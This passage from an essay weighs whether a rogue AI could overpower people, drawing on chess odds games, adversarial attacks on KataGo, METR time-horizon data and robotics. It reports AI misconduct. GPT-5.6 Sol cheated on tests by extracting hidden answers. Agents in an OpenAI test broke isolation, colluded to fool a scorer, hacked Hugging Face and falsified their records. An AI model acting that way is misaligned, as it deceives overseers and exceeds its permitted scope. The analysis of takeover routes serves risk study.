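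Leela is so good at setting traps because it learned from a model of how people play. The model describes people in general rather than any particular opponent, so its predictions can be wrong for an individual. Leela's play assumes an opponent strong enough to score half the points at the given handicap. So if the opening goes well for the human player, Leela often allows an early draw, even against someone it would probably have beaten. Its developers could at least improve the model with as many practice games as they liked. A rogue AI could learn a lot about people from books and conversations, but it would have no equally accurate simulation of a government in a crisis.

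Longer thinking time also helped the human players a lot. At rook odds, Lc0 estimates that Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in blitz and 2321 in slow games. By the Elo formula, a player who would expect to score 3 percent against Leela in blitz would expect to score 50 percent in slow games. The true effect is probably a little smaller, because many of the players in Jerusalem were in their teens or early twenties, and their ratings may have lagged behind their strength. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin also did well in slow games at knight odds. Kaufman reported that Benjamin led 4–3 with one game left, so he could no longer lose the match (quoted in Blass, 2025, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*).

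Lc0's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a public challenge in which time mattered again. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could outscore Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games. Leela started without its queen, and its opponent started without a knight. With three minutes per player, Leela took over 86 percent of the points in the first 300 games, so Kaufman added one second per move. Wins against Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so the change typically gave the winner more than an extra minute. Even then, only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong succeeded, by 20 to 14, after a losing record on his first day. A second challenge, in which Leela starts without both knights, opened on 21 March 2026.

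The chess programmer Christopher Whittington says in *Queen for Knight challenge*, an online discussion (Whittington, 2026), that blitz proves nothing because people blunder so easily at that speed. He asks for games of at least 30 minutes. Kaufman agrees that Leela's rating would be several hundred points lower in long games, but says that such games attract fewer titled players and make cheating harder to detect.

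Whittington is right if the aim is to find out who understands chess better. But a conflict with AI could be more like blitz chess, without the fixed time that a clock gives each player. An attack on computer networks might be over before a committee could meet to discuss it. People would have more time if the AI had to wait for something physical, such as a delivery of chips.

Chess games played at piece odds show that some handicaps are too large for any player to overcome, however skilled. But a lead that is safe against one opponent may not be safe against another. An extra knight was enough for most grandmasters to beat Komodo, but it is not enough for most of them to beat Leela at blitz. Against a superintelligence, people might need a larger lead than any they have, and chess gives no way to calculate how large a lead in armies and power stations would match a lead of a queen or a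 rook.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

In the board game Go, two players place stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The best programs are much stronger than any person. But Wang, Gleave and colleagues found a way to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

The researchers trained an attacking program in games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and the attacker could look up how KataGo would respond in any position. Playing against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead, the attacker first learned to get it to end the game too early, while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this trick with a simple rule, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. They trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it learned to lead KataGo into building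 a large ring of stones, which the attacker then captured. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often did not detect the danger until one move before the capture.

The new attacker won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo when KataGo was set to play far better than the best humans. Searching more deeply helped KataGo only a little. When it searched so deeply that a single move would take over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72 percent of 50 games. Yet the attacker plays ordinary Go so badly that amateurs beat it.

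People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from records of the attacker's games. Without help from a computer, Pelrine then won over 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others: training an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds, and building a Go program around a different type of neural network. Training against known attackers worked well against those attackers, but newly trained attackers beat all three programs, mostly with variations on the ring. One attacker, trained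 with less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train the defender from the nine rounds, won 81 percent of its games against that defender. The defences did make attacks harder, especially when the defended program had more time to think. But as of June 2024, the researchers had found no defence that stopped new attackers, although people can easily explain to a novice how to avoid the trap.

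This is encouraging for people, because an AI can be superhuman on average and still have a weakness that an expert can exploit. But the attack depended on conditions that might not hold in a conflict. The researchers could practise on their own copy of KataGo, which did not learn from its defeats, whereas a superintelligence might correct its mistake after losing once. A program also had to find the weakness before people could exploit it. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited it before then, although KataGo had been public since 2019. An AI could search for blind spots in human defences in the same way.

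### What thought alone cannot predict

Lee argues that organisms, military conflicts, elections and cultures are so complex that nobody will ever fully understand or control them. A clever person can make better guesses and design better experiments, but still has to run the experiments, which is slow and often goes wrong.

Lee supports this with an argument from Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They compare training an AI to evolution, which gave peacocks large, colourful tails that make it harder to flee from predators. They write that engineers cannot foresee the results of training, and that in such cases "you can't predict the specifics no matter how clever you are". Elsewhere they guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" and could then design new forms of life. Lee sees a tension between the two claims, because if no amount of cleverness can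 predict how a complex system will turn out, the AI can't predict it either.

The tension may be smaller than Lee thinks. An engineer who could not have predicted the evolution of birds can still build an aeroplane, because she chooses a design she understands. An AI could likewise avoid the most unpredictable methods and choose a plan that works under many conditions. Lee's point is strongest where the AI has to work with something it did not design, such as a living cell or a foreign army.

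Even a perfect thinker could predict some systems only a limited time ahead. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives the weather as an example and doubts that AI could forecast it much further ahead than people can. In chaotic systems like the weather, small errors in measurement keep growing. If the error in a forecast doubled every two days, measurements twice as accurate would extend the useful forecast by only two days. Measurements a thousand times as accurate would extend it by about 20 days, because a thousand is roughly ten doublings.

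Grace calls the room for improvement above human level "headroom", and some tasks have very little of it. A superintelligence could not beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, where good play always leads to a draw, and it could not make a fork twice as useful as today's. But she thinks competitive tasks probably have a lot of headroom, since success depends on being better than the other competitors.

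War is unpredictable for both sides, and a commander who can see two days further ahead than her enemy does not need to know how the war will end. The limits of prediction are therefore good evidence that an AI's long, intricate plan would not work perfectly the first time, but much weaker evidence that people would win.

Yudkowsky and Soares also reply that superior minds could generalise from "fewer harsh lessons". For example, suppose that one of a million possible recipes for a new alloy works. Someone who tries them one at a time will need about 500,000 tests on average. Someone who understands the subject well enough to design tests that each rule out half of the remaining recipes will need only 20, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The second researcher is 25,000 times as efficient, but if each test takes a month and depends on the result of the one before, she will still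 need 20 months.

An AI might do better if its existing knowledge ruled out most recipes from the start or if each test revealed more than a yes or no. It might do much worse when the experiments involve people, since an election gives one result every few years, and a failed test of a military plan could alert the other side. The reply shows that an AI would not necessarily have to experiment for as long as people do, but not that it could skip the experiments.

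Some writers are confident that a superintelligence would win even though nobody can say how. Nintil discusses their comparison of AI to a strong Go program, which a spectator can be almost certain will win without being able to guess its next move. Similarly, someone in the tenth century trying to list every way to cool a room would never have thought of air conditioning. Nintil accepts that people should expect some surprises, but thinks this example is less worrying today because we roughly know the laws of physics, and many large regularities are very unlikely to be left to exploit. An AI's detailed plans might be impossible to guess, but people could foresee that it would try to acquire resources and protect itself. They can guard the resources it would need without knowing what it would do with them.

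### Does intelligence bring power?

Lee's next example comes from the Second World War. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atom bomb, and the codebreakers at Bletchley Park in Britain made discoveries that helped the Allies win. But none of the scientists he names, who include Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing, gained much political power. Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman kept control because only a government could enrich uranium or intercept enemy messages on the scale needed.

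Perhaps the physicists did not want to rule. Most of them worked for governments whose victory they wanted, so we can learn little from their obedience about what a hostile genius could have done. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union, which helped a rival of his employers build its own bomb. He changed the balance of power without ruling anything or owning any uranium. Lee's examples are good evidence that clever people need an organisation to act on their ideas, but not that the organisation will always stay in control of them.

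Grace has a broader explanation of human power. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in America today. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob can do this because other people made and shared discoveries over many generations, and because banks, factories and communications let strangers work together. On this view, the sailors on Mauritius won because they belonged to a society that could build ships, and a lone human genius without tools might have struggled to catch food.

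A single AI somewhat cleverer than any person should not be able to do alone what a whole society can do. The Manhattan Project employed about a hundred thousand people for several years, even though John von Neumann, a legendarily brilliant mathematician, worked on it. An AI's surroundings also matter. Nintil argues that an AI in a small data centre in the middle of the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest, and that even seventeenth-century London would severely constrain it. It becomes dangerous in a world where it can rent computers and deal with people who never meet it.

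AI systems would start with much of Bob's inheritance. Grace guesses that they would be better than people at drawing on humanity's shared knowledge and at coordinating with one another, which could give them a further advantage. She also says that the outcome depends on the total amount of thinking that AI systems do for their own ends. They probably could not take over the world if together they were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, but they probably could if they were as capable as a million human civilisations. Her argument is therefore much more reassuring about one clever AI than about hundreds of millions of human-level copies.

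Grace also doubts that intelligence is an overwhelming advantage even within a society. She cites an estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. Elected politicians seem to be only slightly more intelligent than average, and Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, is not especially powerful. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also bring power. People might refuse to give AI systems any of these, and Grace knows of no reason why greater intelligence must eventually outweigh everything else.

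Grace anticipates the objection that the gap between two people is tiny compared with the gap between a person and a superintelligence. She replies that people differ a great deal in skill. The best and worst chess players are about 2,000 rating points apart, and she cites guesses that put an amateur between 400 and 2,800 points above someone who moves at random. Her point about chess is fair, but it doesn't settle the matter, because even the cleverest person thinks at human speed, sleeps and has only one body. There are also no data comparing the incomes of people and superintelligences.

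Animals provide mixed evidence about larger gaps in intelligence. Elephants are far cleverer than gnats, but Grace notes that they do not rule gnats or obviously have more control over their surroundings. However, elephants have no reason to fight gnats. When people have wanted the land or meat of other large animals, they have usually got it.

Grace also points out that the usual argument for expecting an AI takeover seems to apply to corporations. A large company can do things far beyond any individual's ability, has goals that differ from society's, and seeks power. Companies cause real problems, but people mostly keep them under control. A defender of the argument can answer that a company consists of people, who may refuse orders, quit or talk to the police. This is a good answer, but it implies that the danger of AI comes partly from the absence of human staff rather than from intelligence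 alone.

After all these doubts, Grace still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern. She rejects only the view that it is overwhelmingly likely.

### One undefended route

Even if intelligence seldom brings power, an AI might need to succeed only once. The Go program KataGo was better than its opponent in almost every kind of position, but lost because of one. People could likewise have better weapons, more money and more allies than a rogue AI and still fail to guard against one important line of attack.

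The odds can look bad for people. Suppose people guard 100 routes to something an AI is trying to reach, and each defence has a 99 percent chance of holding. If the AI can try every route without penalty, its chance of getting through at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

In most conflicts, failed attempts are risky. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, and each failure carries a 10 percent chance that people notice the AI and stop it permanently, its chance of eventually succeeding is about 9 percent, since 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1) is about 0.09. Imperfect defences can therefore protect people well if people are good at noticing failed attacks and act on them. Defences that only block attacks and let the attacker try again offer much less protection.

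Greater intelligence would improve the AI's odds in both calculations, because it could choose more promising routes and hide its failures better. It would gain most from practising in private. The program that beat KataGo lost many games in training, where losing had no consequences, and a rogue AI could practise the same way against any software it could copy. It would find it harder to practise getting past a suspicious guard or a locked door.

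The comparison with Go also omits what happens after a first success. Once KataGo has lost its ring of stones, the game is practically over, but an AI that broke into one computer network would usually have to take many further steps while people looked for it. The exception would be a route straight to catastrophe, such as control of a nuclear arsenal, where one success could be enough for people to lose, even if the AI gained nothing.

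## How far can today's AI systems carry out a plan by themselves?

To carry out a long attack without human help, an AI would have to stick to its goal for days or weeks, notice its own mistakes, and try another approach when one failed. It would also have to hide its purpose from people who could stop it, and learn as it went, because nobody can foresee everything in a conflict.

Suppose a rogue agent tried to run copies of itself on rented servers. It would need money and a believable answer if the rental company asked who the customer was. It would have to notice any failed payment before the company cut it off, and still remember a month later what it had told the company. An agent that did most of these things brilliantly could still be caught because it failed at one of them.

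Whether an AI system can act independently is a separate question from whether it would do so against people's wishes. Most tests of AI agents measure only ability. For example, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined in September how much Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research. METR did not try to assess the model's alignment, meaning how far its aims and behaviour match what people want.

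A model's disposition is harder to measure because the model may behave better than usual when it recognises a test. METR's *Notes* describe research from November 2026 in which recent models were increasingly able to distinguish alignment tests from ability tests.

### How METR measures long tasks

The best-known measure of how well AI agents work independently is METR's time horizon, the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. If an agent has a 50 percent time horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

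METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to work as fast as they can, then averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Software and human reviewers look for cheating, and METR fits a curve to the results.

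*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, uses a curve that can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's 50 percent time horizon, and b measures how steeply the agent's success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent's chance of success is one half.

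A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. For long tasks, METR has in mind work such as repairing a complicated program, where each repair reveals new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would not make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could share them out. METR also compares agents with people who are new to the job, like a freelancer on the first day. An employee who knew the project would often be much faster.

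The table gives METR's estimates for seven models. The first five come from Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the last two from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

| Model | Released or tested | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
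| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counts cheating |

Time horizons have grown faster than some specialists expected. In January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, whose report supplied Karnofsky's inputs, predicted that the longest would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, as Cotra reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

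The original paper found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. If the leading model could do 16-hour tasks in early 2026, doubling every four months would raise the time horizon to 128 hours (more than three working weeks) a year later, while doubling every seven months would raise it to about 52 hours.

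### The tests have become too easy

The latest figures are much less certain than the older ones. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes David Rein of METR as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and it has few left. Only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

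The time people need for long tasks is uncertain too. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the time horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The evidence that agents are improving fast is therefore fairly strong, and much stronger than the evidence that a particular model can do a day's work.

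OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests, which made its result almost useless. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden material that spelled out the expected answer. METR's estimate is either 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it counts the runs with cheating, and METR trusts neither figure.

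In November 2026 METR added tasks that would take people far longer and others that are more open-ended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure.

### Half the time is not often enough

An agent that succeeds half the time is useful to an employer, who can discard the failures. A rogue agent would usually need better odds, because a failed attempt could expose it. METR therefore also reports an 80 percent time horizon, which is much shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's first results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. The larger set of tasks later raised the 50 percent figure to about three hours. For Claude Mythos Preview, the 80 percent figure is about four hours, against at least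 16 at 50 percent.

METR does not publish a 99 percent time horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. GPT-5's two values imply that b is about 0.8, and the curve then gives a rough estimate of half a minute for the 99 percent horizon. The true figure could be quite different, because tasks that short are far from those on which METR has its best evidence. But the estimate suggests how short tasks would have to be before anyone could rely on such an agent not to make a mistake.

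The tasks are also easier than a conflict in ways unrelated to length. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points to differences from real work that METR itself listed: the tasks involve no other agents to work with or compete against, few require the agent to conserve a limited resource, and very few punish a mistake. In a war, the enemy adapts, money and machines run out, and a single mistake can be fatal. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program checks it.

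Models that score higher on METR's tasks also tend to do better in real work, as OpenAI's figures below suggest. Witkin therefore goes too far in concluding that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers or endanger people. Still, a 16-hour time horizon doesn't show that a model can carry out 16 hours of a secret campaign.

### The arithmetic of long plans

A simple calculation shows why long plans are hard. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the plan. Its chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ.

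| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Chance of completing 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | Under 1% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 61% |

A small gain in reliability makes a large difference to a long plan. If a plan has 500 steps and any error ruins it, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% per step raises the chance of success about ninetyfold, from 0.7% to 61%.

Real agents can retry failed steps, so this arithmetic doesn't prove that they will never manage long plans, as people sometimes argue. Suppose an agent gets 99 percent of steps right, notices nine out of ten of its errors and can repeat a failed step once. A step then ruins the plan only if the agent misses the error or fails again, which happens about 0.11 percent of the time. The chance of completing 500 steps rises from under 1 percent to about 58 percent, although the agent is no better at any single step.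 Noticing mistakes can therefore matter as much as avoiding them. The paper that introduced time horizons attributes their growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

Retrying works only if the mistake can be undone. A programmer whose test fails can change the code and run it again, but an agent that sends a threatening message to the wrong official can't take the message back.

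An agent's errors are not independent. Imagine 100 runs of a 100-step plan, with 100 errors in the 10,000 steps, which makes the agent 99 percent reliable per step. If the errors fall at random, about 37 runs will have none. But if they all come from five runs in which the agent misunderstood its instructions at the start, the other 95 will succeed.

METR's results show that failures are spread unevenly across tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six attempts on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been an independent coin toss, it would have succeeded in all six on only one task in 64, and failed in all six just as rarely.

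This limits what an AI side could gain from running more copies. GPT-5 failed a third of the tasks on every attempt, and more attempts probably wouldn't help much with those unless one copy found a different approach or got outside help. If the attempts had been independent coin tosses, six of them would have produced at least one success on 98 percent of tasks.

The 50 and 80 percent time horizons are another sign that the simple model is wrong. If every minute of work carried the same small risk of a fatal error, the 80 percent horizon would be about 32 percent as long as the 50 percent one, since ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 is about 0.32. GPT-5's was only 18 percent as long. It failed some fairly short tasks and completed some long ones, so length was only part of what made a task hard.

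### Real research work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents completed its researchers' tasks on their own. Between March and October, the share rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks that would take four to eight hours. OpenAI estimated these figures itself, and outsiders cannot check them.

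Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time when monitoring training runs, 35 percent when launching them, and 25 percent when writing the software that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. This is a serious weakness in an agent working alone, because it would build its next steps on those mistakes.

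Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses these data to argue that METR's chart greatly exaggerates what agents can do. He calculates that agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, even after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. By his reckoning, estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. METR had expected a smaller gap, since an expert in a particular field may work up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled people it hires.

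Naam is right that benchmark hours are not the same as hours of real work. However, a researcher who steps in to help an agent may be doing so to save time, and the agent might have succeeded without her. The figures for longer tasks also nearly tripled in seven months, so we can infer little from today's gap about how agents will do in a few years.

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on a harder kind of problem in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents the central questions of two good papers that were still unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders may have preferred answers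 that resembled their own. Still, the agents had enough time and technical skill, but struggled with other parts of research.

METR found a similar weakness when it gave agents large budgets. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how six AI models each tried to improve on an advanced entry, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. The best model improved it by about 1.5 percent. METR estimates that people spend about $2,500 for each percent, so $10,000 would buy an improvement of about 4 percent, but it calls this estimate very uncertain. The models tested were also not the newest.

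One task in METR's November tests was to design new tests of AI models. METR's staff judged none of the agents' designs useful. The agents also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

AI agents do best at tasks where they can quickly see whether they have succeeded. These include programming and much of computer hacking, because an intruder soon knows whether a break-in has worked. An agent cannot quickly tell whether it has chosen the right war aim or correctly judged an ally's loyalty. A rogue agent in 2026 might therefore be dangerously good at breaking into systems but poor at deciding what to do next.

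### What the agents did in 2026

The July attack on Hugging Face gives better evidence about some of these abilities than any planned test, because nobody had told the agents to cooperate or to attack the company. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what two METR employees and a scientist from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found when they investigated the attack at OpenAI's offices.

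On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. Some had received impossible tasks by mistake, and many of those agents began looking for ways to cheat. One found a way to leave messages for others, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were using it. By 13 July roughly 1,200 had joined and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack.

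The agents showed considerable initiative and organisation. About ten hours after the board started, a new agent with the same task as the board's founder received the founder's notes and began assigning work. It sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. They developed simple rules for claiming work or calling a halt, although they sometimes ignored one another or quarrelled. Together they achieved things that Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability could not have achieved, even if it had run for a very long time.

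Some agents also gave up their own chances of success to help the group. To learn how the scoring worked, an agent might have to try something that would probably make it fail its own task. Other agents looked for those with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. A number volunteered, and some crashed or ended their own runs while sending back useful information.

Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to understand how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it into passing impossible tasks, and that the agents hoped to find clues on Hugging Face. Stealing the answers mattered less, since many agents were already sure their tasks had no honest solution. The agents recognised the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they thought it would help the group's efforts to cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help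 their "peers". Of 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90 percent quickly took part.

The agents tried hard to conceal what they had done, but their efforts were misdirected. At least a fifth of the agents studied expressed an interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the records examined contained small falsifications. The agents did this because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read the records. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to fool the scorer and gave no sign of trying to deceive people. They showed little interest in disguising their written reasoning, which made it much easier to find out what they had done.

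The investigators relied on the agents' reasoning, which may not reveal everything that drove the agents. They also had only six days in total at OpenAI, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report. They say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions.

New agents could read what others had written and carry on, so the goal outlasted some of the agents. But by the morning of 12 July many runs had ended, including those of every main coordinator of the attack that the investigators identified. The attack had also produced little to help with the scorer, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. Nothing in the report suggests that the agents wanted to survive the test, set up a refuge or gain lasting power over anyone.

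The attack shows that agents will take power they have not been given when it seems useful, even without a lasting wish for power. The agents were only trying to get a passing grade, yet they broke into another company and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own systems. Someone worried about AI takeover could argue that an agent with a more ambitious task and more time might take more, which is a strong argument for keeping agents under control. The attack is much weaker evidence that agents would hold on to power against determined resistance, since they pursued the attack less once it stopped helping.

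Anthropic's models also entered the systems of three organisations in 2026, during tests that people had set up wrongly. These cases confirm that agents can do real damage outside a laboratory. They are weaker evidence of how agents are disposed to act, because an agent in a badly built test may mistake a real target for part of the test. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, knew they were going beyond their test.

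So far, the agents' misconduct has been fairly easy to see. METR found this somewhat reassuring after testing GPT-5.6 Sol, because whatever made the cheating visible should also help expose worse behavior. But it warned that if later models showed far fewer bad tendencies, "we’d be worried that models may have learned to evade detection".

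## What can AI do in the physical world through machines?

An AI can hack computers through software alone, but it needs people or machines to replace a burnt-out chip or keep a technician away from a power switch. Software can move objects without a person's help in three ways. It can control a general-purpose robot, steer a vehicle or weapon, or operate the valves, motors and switches of an industrial plant.

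For now, AI systems would find it easier to get people to act for them than to use robots for the same tasks, according to the Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* (2026). The institute, a new nonprofit that wants more research on the dangers of AI-controlled robots, expects this to change soon.

### How many robots there are

Humanoid robots, which have two arms and either legs or a wheeled base, are the closest substitute for a human body. Fortune (2026) cites a count of just over 13,000 shipped in 2025. Makers shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

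Counts of humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 vary widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives figures of 19,100, over 22,000 and over 30,000. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports an industry official's claim of more than 40,000 from China alone. Even the highest figure is one new robot for every 200,000 people on Earth.

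Few of these robots do useful work. Counterpoint found that over 60 percent of those shipped in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, data collection or research, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. Manufacturing took 13 percent and warehouses and logistics took 5 percent, together about 4,000 robots in six months (Counterpoint Research, 2026). Most of the growth since then has come from places such as theme parks and shops, while factories and warehouses are still running trials.

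Robots are getting much cheaper. The equivalent of a humanoid that cost about $1 million in the mid-2000s now costs around $50,000, and the average price of humanoids from the Chinese maker Unitree fell by 72 percent between 2023 and 2025. International Business Times' *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026* (2026) lists Unitree's small G1 at $13,500 and NEO, a household robot, at $20,000. NEO and Atlas, a factory robot from Boston Dynamics, each run for about four hours on a battery.

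Makers publish little about how long a robot works between repairs. The best public evidence of endurance comes from a BMW factory in South Carolina, where one model worked for 1,250 hours over 11 months and loaded 90,000 metal parts, according to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*. That is about five hours per working day, all on a single task, and the totals don't include how often somebody had to fix the machine.

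### What robots can do unaided

Robots have become impressive athletes. Engineers train a neural network in many simulations until it can balance and coordinate a robot's whole body (Quanta Magazine, 2026). In 2026 a humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any person has, while the best robot a year earlier took more than 20. But Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) quotes a robotics executive who says dancing is comparatively easy because "the floor doesn't do anything." Handling objects is harder because they can respond to the robot's touch, as a bag of crisps does when it changes shape in a robot's grip.

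The table shows that success depends heavily on the task. The nut-feeding result is Xiaomi's own claim, reported in CHIP's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026). The other results come from a review by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

| Task | Success rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied goods in a warehouse | Over 99% | A workplace designed around the robot |
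| Folding napkins for 24 hours | 99.4% | One kind of item, at 60% of human speed |
| Feeding nuts into a car assembly station | 98% (people: about 99%) | One practised task |
| Folding jeans | 75% | At least ten times slower than a person |
| Household challenges, such as using a key | About 52% | Separate training for most tasks |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | No robot has done it | One robot can position planks while a person drives the screws |

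All the successes in the table are on tasks the robots had practised. Developers seldom publish success rates for unfamiliar tasks, and Epoch AI warns against assuming that a robot can transfer its skill to new objects or places unless its makers have demonstrated this. The company Physical Intelligence has shown robots folding 50 unfamiliar items in a new home and tidying bedrooms they had never seen. But in a Chinese pharmacy warehouse, engineers had to retrain a robot every time a new product arrived. An analyst quoted in TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime* says "the system falls apart rapidly" when robots are given tasks they are not well trained for.

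Unfamiliar surroundings are a bigger problem for robots in a conflict than in a factory. A factory owner can arrange the building to suit the robot and call a technician when it stops. A robot defending a rogue AI's data centre would face people deliberately making its surroundings unfamiliar, for example by blocking a door or cutting the lights.

### Is the brain or the body holding robots back?

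Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated what limits humanoid robots in an interview (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*). Tens of thousands of humanoids already exist, and Cotra leans toward poor software as the main reason they are not very useful. She believes the same was true of self-driving cars. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are also far from good enough. He mentions their hands first, then their energy use, reliability and repair costs.

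Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-created the Roomba vacuum cleaner, makes the most detailed argument about hands in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes a laboratory film in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

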